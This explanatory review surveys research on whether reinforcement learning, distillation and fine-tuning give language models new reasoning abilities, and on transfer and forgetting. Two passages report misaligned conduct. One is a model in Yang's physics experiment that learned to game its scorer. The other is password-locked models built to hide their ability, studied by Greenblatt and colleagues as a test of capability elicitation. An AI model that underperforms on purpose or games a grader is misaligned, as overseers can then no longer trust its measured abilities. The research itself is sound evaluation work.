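A merged model can match its teachers on the tasks used for merging and still get worse at harder ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, mainly with Qwen3-8B. They made three specialists by reinforcement learning on the mathematics collections GSM8K (school problems), MATH and DAPO. Students that started from the original Qwen3-8B then learned from one, two or all three specialists. For comparison, they also trained the model by reinforcement learning on the same mixtures of problems, without teachers. A separate experiment used the much stronger Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

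Students of a single specialist reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on GSM8K and MATH problems, and students of Qwen3-32B reached 99.3%. On the AMC and AIME competitions, however, every group scored below the original Qwen3-8B on average:

| Model | Change from the original on AMC and AIME, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specialists | −11.4 |
| Students of one specialist | −8.6 |
| Students of two or three specialists | −11.2 |
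| Reinforcement learning on the same mixtures | −15.7 |
| Students of Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

Merging by distillation therefore did less damage than mixed reinforcement learning. Distillation also changed the weights less, which may explain the difference, though Wang and colleagues have not established that smaller weight changes cause less forgetting.

The way the benchmarks were sorted exaggerates some of these losses. A benchmark counted as similar to the training data only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so it counted as different only if at least one specialist had lost ground. The experiment with Qwen3-32B is less open to this objection because that teacher was not used in the sorting and was generally better than the student at competition problems.

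In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations needed to solve a problem. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then made a specialist by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. A student that learned from this specialist acquired 93–96% of the specialist's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17.

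Wang and colleagues propose two causes: teachers that have lost ability, and training problems that cover too narrow a range. The second probably matters because a student model working on school problems rarely writes the kind of reasoning that a competition problem needs, so even an excellent teacher has little chance to correct that reasoning.

To address both causes, they used Qwen3-32B as the teacher and replaced 10% of the GSM8K problems with problems from OpenR1, a broader mathematics collection. The student then beat the original model on all five benchmarks and matched its teacher on AIME. But these AIME scores are pass@8, whereas the earlier ones are averages over eight attempts, so the new scores are weaker evidence about the student's default behaviour.

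Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require a stronger teacher. They mixed in programming prompts on which the original model acted as the teacher, much as Thinking Machines had done to restore lost assistant behaviour. For a student of the GSM8K specialist, this raised the AIME 2025 average from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%, and lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.18 points. The added prompts improved five of eight scores outside the specialist's field of training.

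Merged models also had trouble combining separately learned skills. One student learned programming from one larger model and reading long documents from another. It improved at both, but its score on programming questions about long documents stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Another student learned programming and tool use from a single larger teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, which requires both, its score rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, while the teacher scored 9.8%. The teachers had about four times as many parameters as the students, so the students' smaller size may explain part of the gap.

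Zhang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since on-policy distillation raised their model's average on tests outside the four fields. Their student was weaker at the start and learned from four varied fields, whereas Qwen3-8B was already good at competition mathematics and often trained on much easier problems. Developers who merge a dozen specialists use even broader data, which should reduce the losses. Using a larger model may not reduce them by itself. In a smaller trial with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the problem became minor.

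## New abilities or more dependable old ones

The soft-prompt results suggest that reinforcement learning had mainly taught the specialists to use abilities they already had. Researchers disagree about how widely this holds. A base model would solve any problem given unlimited attempts, so the practical question is whether a trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in any feasible number of attempts.

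A higher average success rate does not show whether a model has gained new abilities or become more dependable at old ones. In an example adapted from *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), training raises a model's success rate from 50% to 90% on two problems and lowers it from 50% to 0.3% on a third. The average rises from 50% to 60%, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls from 100% to 85%.

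### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt. But the base models improved more with extra attempts, and after tens or hundreds of them they had solved more problems at least once than the trained models on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images.

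Lucky guesses could have produced this result in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K's school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to find some others that it could find before.

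Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning to see which problems the model then solved more or less often. On training problems that the original model had solved 65 to 128 times, the success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points, but on those it had solved one to four times, it rose by only 0.6 points. Of the test problems in this rarely solved group, 17% dropped to zero successes. GRPO can produce this pattern because most groups of attempts at a rarely solved problem contain no success and so give no training signal, while the easier problems keep changing the weights that all problems share, which can make the rare solution rarer.

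### Sharpening without training

If training only sharpens a model, better sampling from the base model should bring similar gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability p(x) of each complete text x to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 40%, "ba" and "bb" with 25% each, and "aa" never, with the remaining 10% going to texts that start with other letters. Sharpening each token separately favours starting with "b", which has a total probability of 50%. With α = 2, the whole-text method gives "a" a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and "b" a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so it favours starting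 with "a", which leads to the most likely text. In a mathematics problem, this can favour an unusual first step that leads to one convincing solution over a common first step that leads to many doubtful ones.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then compares the probabilities of the two versions, usually keeps the more likely one and repeats. The method needs no verifier or training data. They report that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and sometimes beat it on tasks outside GRPO's training, such as HumanEval, without the usual loss of variety. The repeated rewriting is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

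Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, later applied the original method to three other base models, with less favourable results. It raised MATH-500 scores by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers that never reached a result rose from 12% to 22%. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, since one of Karan and Du's models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves even when trained with random rewards. At least for Qwen3 on hard problems, this form of sharpening does not reproduce everything reinforcement learning does.

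### What the theory requires of the base model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse how training could build sharpening into a model's weights. In their main case, the model rewards itself with the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives an answer. If training also penalises distance from the base model with strength β, the ideal result is

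$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Karan and Du sample from this distribution, with α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty of β = 1/3 gives α = 4.

The number of samples this takes depends on how likely the base model already is to write its single most probable answer, y*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, averaged over problems:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

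If y* has a probability of 1% on every problem, C is 100. If it has a probability of 50% on half the problems and 0.1% on the rest, C is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, and the harder half contributes 500 of that. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the base model's samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Filtered fine-tuning comes close to this minimum. It cannot do much better because a developer cannot select an answer the model never generated.

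Huang and colleagues also prove that a method that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on C, provided that it can learn enough about other answers from the ones it tries, so the theorem does not rule out reinforcement learning going further. They also assume that the most probable answer is a good one, which is not always true. In their experiments, picking the most probable of 50 answers, instead of the most likely token at each step, raised Mistral 7B's MATH score by 26% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's by 7%.

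Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to models that reward themselves over several rounds. Training fails on a problem, by their definition, if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For a single round with n samples, they prove that in the worst case

$$\text{failure rate} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

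where κ₀ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, Π is the set of models that training could produce, and the sign ≳ leaves out logarithmic factors. Long answers make κ₀ enormous. If the likeliest token has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

Fu and colleagues argue that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Their upper limit on failures after T rounds is proportional to

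$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}$$

where c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any problem in any round. The term with κ₀ does shrink quickly. But c includes the starting model, so 1/√c is always at least as large as √κ₀, and further rounds can at most halve the limit. The guarantee also concerns confidence, not correctness. The model that learned to give the same final answer to almost every question, in the majority-voting experiments, would pass this test.

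### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher simply because it finishes its answers within a test's token limit. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from the others in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made each one by applying reinforcement learning to a model that already reasoned at length. Yang compared each with its starting model, using eight answers per problem and several token limits.

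The analysis divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, or reaching an answer within the limit more often
- reliability, or being right more often when the model does finish
- reach, or solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same count in the other direction

Leaving reach aside, suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, so it scores 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and 60% of those are right, so it scores 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points (0.30 × 0.60) come from finishing more answers and 6 points (0.60 × 0.10) come from greater reliability on the answers it finishes.

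At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in whether models finished within the limit made up 82% of the combined changes in finishing and reliability. Many starting models needed only a higher token limit. On problems Yang selected because training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% at that limit and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

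The next table shows average changes, in percentage points, on 300 physics problems. Each model kept the token limit from its own training.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| Sixteen whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach averaged 0.3 points and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets, which also included MATH-500, recent competition mathematics and 671 harder physics problems.

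Most of the trained model's small apparent advantage did not hold up when checked. Yang examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. In another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang generated new answers, and in nine it depended on the form of the answer. Only three showed a real difference in physics. A less thorough check of 23 other cases found two more.

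Yang also looked for the decisive reasoning steps in the trained models' solutions. Language models acting as readers identified 26 of them, on problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts. All 26 also appeared somewhere in the starting model's answers. Its wrong answers often contained the step too, but on 17 of the 26 problems the model did not follow it through in those answers.

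In a separate experiment, Yang tried to add knowledge. The base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, solved at most 16 of 160 hard physics problems in eight attempts each. What it usually lacked was the set-up, meaning the choice of physical principles and relevant quantities. Plain reinforcement learning raised its score on new problems from 16% to 26%, mostly through finishing. Yang then supplied the set-up in five ways:

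- Hints in the prompt brought a score one point above plain reinforcement learning, which could be chance.
- A teacher's full derivations brought a score five points below it.
- Having the model write out the set-up first brought a score three points below it.
- A model fine-tuned to begin with questions about the set-up ended at the base model's level.
- A model rewarded for its set-ups learned to game the scorer.

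Training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but it did not help with other problems. The experiment ran for at most 60 updates, usually with one run per method, so it cannot show what larger-scale training would do.

The comparison of released models is stronger evidence, though its definition of reach leaves out some possible new abilities. It excludes problems that the starting model never solved but on which it left some attempts unfinished, and these accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. The definition can also count problems that the starting model could sometimes solve as new ability, because eight failures in a row show only that p is probably below 31%. Even so, reach was close to zero. The starting models had already learned from stronger teachers, which may have left reinforcement learning with less to add.

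### Changing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues asked which of a trained model's token choices produce its gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

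Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model almost always did, raised its score to 13.2%, a surprisingly large effect for one word. The later replacements added another 5.2 points but were hard to imitate with simple rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. About three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

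The mixed answers also varied more than the trained model's. All figures except those in the last column come from a larger run with 256 or 512 answers per problem.

| Qwen3-4B on AIME | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Different openings among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% | 15.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% | 3.2 |
| Base model with replaced tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% | 9.7 |

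With 256 attempts, the base model had caught up with the trained one, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and the mixture scored six points higher than both. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The mixture has to run both models for every token, so it is a way to study training rather than to get answers with less compute.

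This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it must have had most of the skills required. But 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and at each of them the base model gave a different token a higher probability. If it gave each of the 250 tokens a 30% chance, the probability of it producing all of them would be about 1 in 10^131. It doesn't need those exact tokens to solve the problem, since most are only changes of wording. Still, small changes at individual tokens can add up to an answer that the base model would almost never write.

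### Evidence that training extends ability

Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that ProRL, their method of training for much longer than usual, produced new reasoning patterns and let models solve more problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss of coverage. They suspected that earlier studies had found no new abilities because training stopped too soon and covered only one subject.

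Yang's comparison includes a later version, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps on material that included science. Its whole gain on physics came from finishing within its limit of about 8,000 tokens. It dependably solved three problems that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts, and the reverse never happened. It also accounts for two of the five real differences in physics that Yang found. If problems with unfinished attempts also counted as unsolved, its reach would be 6.7 points, the highest of the models checked this way. This is some sign of new ability. But across 16 models, the number of training steps had little relation to reach, so longer training alone does not seem to produce new ability.

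Wen and colleagues argue that lucky guesses make base models look better than they are. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. When they checked only final answers, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they also required a judge model to accept the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every number of attempts k up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500, because the base model could solve most problems properly, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

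Guessing is a serious problem at such large k, since 1,024 blind guesses at an AIME question include the right answer 64% of the time. On the other hand, the judge had only 8 billion parameters and may have scored the trained model higher for its tidier style, although the researchers checked examples by hand. Wen and colleagues also found a lasting advantage on programming tests, which are harder to pass by guessing. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models, so the result probably depends on the training.

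Kim and colleagues tested whether a model trained by reinforcement learning gives the same kind of correct answers as its base model, only more often. Fine-tuning the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on up to eight of its own correct answers per problem raised its score on new problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Using the trained model's correct answers instead raised the score to 74.2%, close to the trained model's own 74.8%. The trained model's answers were not noticeably longer and did not use words such as "wait" noticeably more often, so the researchers could not say what made them better.

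They conclude that the model produced no answers of this quality before training. The experiment shows that such answers were at least uncommon, but the base model might have written a few among thousands of ordinary ones. They also fine-tuned only once, on stored answers. When Xiong and colleagues kept drawing fresh answers from the improving model, filtering performed nearly as well as GRPO. The better answers could therefore have developed gradually, as each round made slightly better ones likely enough to select.

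Kim and colleagues also tested whether a teacher can extend a student's ability. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote solutions only to problems that the student had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training on these solutions raised the student's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared when both models were given many attempts per problem. By contrast, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. The base model solved 56.7% in 256 attempts and no more in 512.

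The researchers argue that distillation extends ability only when it brings new knowledge, not just reasoning habits. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of new knowledge. DeepSeek's dataset was more than 25 times as large as theirs could have been, and it came from a different teacher. Training on more examples or harder problems might have extended the student's ability without adding any knowledge.

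*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a June 2026 study by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), combines a little teaching with reinforcement learning. Each of its three rounds has the same steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out how hard it is for the current model.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it solves only rarely and ten just beyond its reach.
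3. Train with GRPO on a range of problems that includes enough solvable ones to give a signal.

Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases that the original models had failed in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the original models had solved.

These gains are the largest on this side of the argument, but the starting scores raise doubts about how much of the ability was new. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5% with one attempt. A short output limit or trouble with the answer format could cause such a low score, and training could then raise it without adding any mathematical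 ability. The count of unsolved problems is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the study lists 86, but its benchmark scores imply 53. Even if all the gains are real, they are partly due to the teacher, as with other hint methods.

### Tiny probabilities and long tasks

Sampling a base model repeatedly cannot show that it is unable to solve a problem. If all n attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for 256 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts. A problem that the model solves only after further training might therefore have had an earlier success rate of zero, or one in 10,000.

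This distinction matters little to a user. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and the success rate p rises from one in a million to one in two. The average cost of a success falls from $10,000 to two cents, and a user without a verifier can now get a right answer half the time. Whether this is called sharpening or a new ability, the model can now do something it could not do in practice before. Chen and colleagues' small model made a similar jump on code-breaking puzzles. The distinction matters more to a developer, who can select successes if p is 0.1% but has to add knowledge, easier problems or a better teacher if p is zero.

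More dependable steps can also make a long task solvable for the first time. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability s, it completes the task with probability s^20.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on 20 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | About 1 million |
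| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 98% | 67% | 1.5 |

A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time has all the skills the task needs, since it would soon succeed at any one step if it could retry it. Yet it has only a 0.02% chance of completing the whole task in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 96.6% per step, it completes the task half the time. A pass@256 test would then show a large new ability on the whole task but none on the separate steps. Even an improvement from 90% to 93% per step, about the average reliability gain in Yang's sixteen models, nearly doubles the success rate on the whole task, from 12% to 23%.

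Real tasks can be easier or harder than this calculation suggests. A model that notices its mistakes can repeat a step instead of starting again. With a perfect check after each step, the 50% model would need only about 40 step attempts to finish, so learning to check can help as much as making fewer mistakes. But an early mistake often makes later steps harder, and a model that can never do one of the 20 steps will fail the task even if it perfects the other 19.

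## Whether the new default carries over to other tasks

More dependable steps are worth most if they stay dependable outside the training set. Transfer to tasks outside it can mean four things:

- solving new problems of the same type, such as unseen equations after training on equations
- solving harder problems, such as competition questions after training on school mathematics
- improving in other subjects, such as chemistry after training on mathematics
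- improving at work that no automatic check can grade, such as essays, research plans and philosophical arguments

The new behaviour can fail to carry over even to new problems of the same type. SDPO, for example, taught models to solve the programming problems they trained on but made them worse at unseen ones.

### Restoring an ability that a model hides

Transfer is easiest when a model already has the whole ability but doesn't use it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models by training models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam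 covering many subjects.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while on MMLU it took a few hundred demonstrations. Poor demonstrations were less effective, however many there were. Models fine-tuned on examples from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level.

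In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one topic or difficulty level also almost completely restored performance on the others. Demonstrations in either programming or mathematics helped restore performance in the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, how far the recovery spread depended on the subject. Demonstrations from a field in which the researchers had never locked the model did little to restore performance.

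A locked model contains two complete ways of answering, and training only has to change which one it uses. Suppose it starts with 99% of its weight on the weak way, and a demonstration is 200 tokens long. If the strong way gives each token a probability just 10% higher than the weak way does, it makes the whole demonstration about 190 million times as likely. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation exactly, but it may help explain why one long example can be enough to switch the model, while a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question provides much less evidence. If much the same choice controls the model's answers in every subject, changing it in programming also changes it in mathematics.

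Strengthening a weak ability takes more than changing which approach a model chooses. If a model often makes mistakes at individual steps, a demonstration can show it which steps to write, but the model still has to get better at carrying them out. That improvement may not carry over to other tasks. For example, practice with fractions may not help with geometry.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried expert iteration without demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults, as long as the visible answers included some successes. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that there was rarely a correct answer to reward.

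Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to restore than those in their experiments, because they had specifically trained the strong behaviour before hiding it. When they locked tiny models from the start of training, restoring the ability took two to four times as many demonstrations.

### New problems under changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model learns a skill or only the version of it in the training set. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards by arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new rule. In the other task, street navigation, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

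The researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on each task, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation.

| Unfamiliar version | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with new values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation with "left" and "right" (text, per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
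| Red cards after training on black ones (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities after training in New York (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by a loss of spatial sense. A model that always answers "north" cannot be right when the only choices are "left" and "right", so the new default probably overrode the instructions.

Reinforcement learning had an extra advantage in this experiment, because the model received the checker's comments and could try again. On the text version of the card game, training with up to ten tries raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points, while training with one try raised it by only 0.5. Reinforcement learning also depended on the first round of fine-tuning. Without that round, the model rambled and reinforcement learning failed. After too much fine-tuning, the model kept applying the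 training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

### Harder problems

Transfer to harder problems is less reliable. In Openhagen Worlds, the model learned to solve most of the easiest versions of a hidden-rule task but none of the harder ones. Student models of a specialist trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations also kept less of its gain on problems with 15 to 17 operations.

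*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger jump. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on long worked attempts at Countdown, the game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 14.7% to 41.7%. The same training barely helped InternLM2.5-20B, whose score rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. Countdown teaches no geometry or number theory, so Qwen must already have been capable of the mathematics that the competition requires. The training apparently taught it to check its work and change course, which is closer to restoring a hidden ability than to building a new one.

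### Other subjects

In mid-2025, the evidence seemed to favour reinforcement learning here as well. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that many had improved in mathematics without improving much elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently than those fine-tuned on examples.

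The public models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B and another by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Each row of the table averages four tests.

| Tests | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
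| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Programming, science, medicine and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and detecting false claims | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Some of these changes have little to do with ability. On a planning test, the original model scored 10.7%, and both kinds of training raised it above 65%. Without that test, the scores in the second row would be 36.6%, 37.5% and 46.2%, so fine-tuning barely improved results across the other three subjects. On HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no answer on whether a text contains a false claim, fine-tuning lowered the score from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the fine-tuned model had probably stopped answering in the required form.

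More training can reverse the losses. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions, also from Qwen3-32B. They saw the same weak transfer after one pass through the data, but over eight passes, many scores outside mathematics fell and then recovered to above their starting level. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Repetition mattered more than variety. With the same number and size of updates, training on 2,500 solutions eight times gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 once. Training on a lower-quality collection of solutions reduced the programming score to 20.4%.

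*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had already argued that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the data are suitable. In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that most comparisons also give reinforcement learning far more data. It may train on eight answers per problem, while fine-tuning gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of non-mathematical tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

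Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did less well than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, came close. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, so that the total number of answers was also the same, matched it. Wrong answers can help because many of their steps are right. The best mixture of answers beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of them came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

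Larger sets of answers also contained more of the rarely used solution methods. Models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often outside mathematics, and solved more questions with them. The larger sets differed in other ways too, so this is only a correlation, but it is a reason to keep several different solutions to a problem when filtering.

Answer format complicates this comparison too. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and one fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so an average that includes these scores partly measures whether a model states its choice in the expected way.

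There is still good evidence that some reasoning habits transfer between technical subjects. Yang measured small gains in physics after training mainly on mathematics, but a mathematics specialist's soft prompt also helped with science. Both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can produce this transfer, though fine-tuning needs enough good examples and a model strong enough to learn from them.

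### Why a model's own answers change it less

Training on one task can also worsen performance on others, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and compared models that reached the same score on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning on outside examples lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

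Their explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has many correct solutions, some closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a model sees a picture of an even digit and may name any even digit. At first it says 4 with probability 40%, 2 with probability 10%, and an odd digit the remaining 50% of the time. Ideally, reinforcement learning doubles the probability of both right answers, to 80% and 20%, which puts the new model 0.7 nats from the original. If the outside examples always say 2, fine-tuning moves the model to 100% for 2, which is 2.3 nats from the original. Both trained models are always right, but the fine-tuned one has changed over three times as much.

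Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on a task like this and measured its KL divergence from the original network on the new task. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments. When they chose the training labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

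Another experiment tested whether GRPO preserves old abilities because it learns from failures. Filtered fine-tuning with constant resampling, which trains only on the model's own fresh successes, preserved them about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from another model's failures did not. Filtered fine-tuning should therefore do relatively little damage to old abilities, although rarer successes require a larger change to the model.

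Several 2026 studies challenge this account. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read images on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting there too. They suspect that earlier tests used older data sets that the models had partly seen in their original training. Penalising KL divergence on the new task did not prevent the loss, and they argue that the divergence on the old task is what matters. They prove that

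$$\text{loss on the old task} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. For a pass/fail task with answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token guarantees a loss of at most ten percentage points. The guarantee works in one direction only, because a model can change its wording a great deal and still be right.

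That may be what happened in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026). A small model kept more of its old ability after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, even though it diverged further from the original. The study measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, so this result is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues than it appears.

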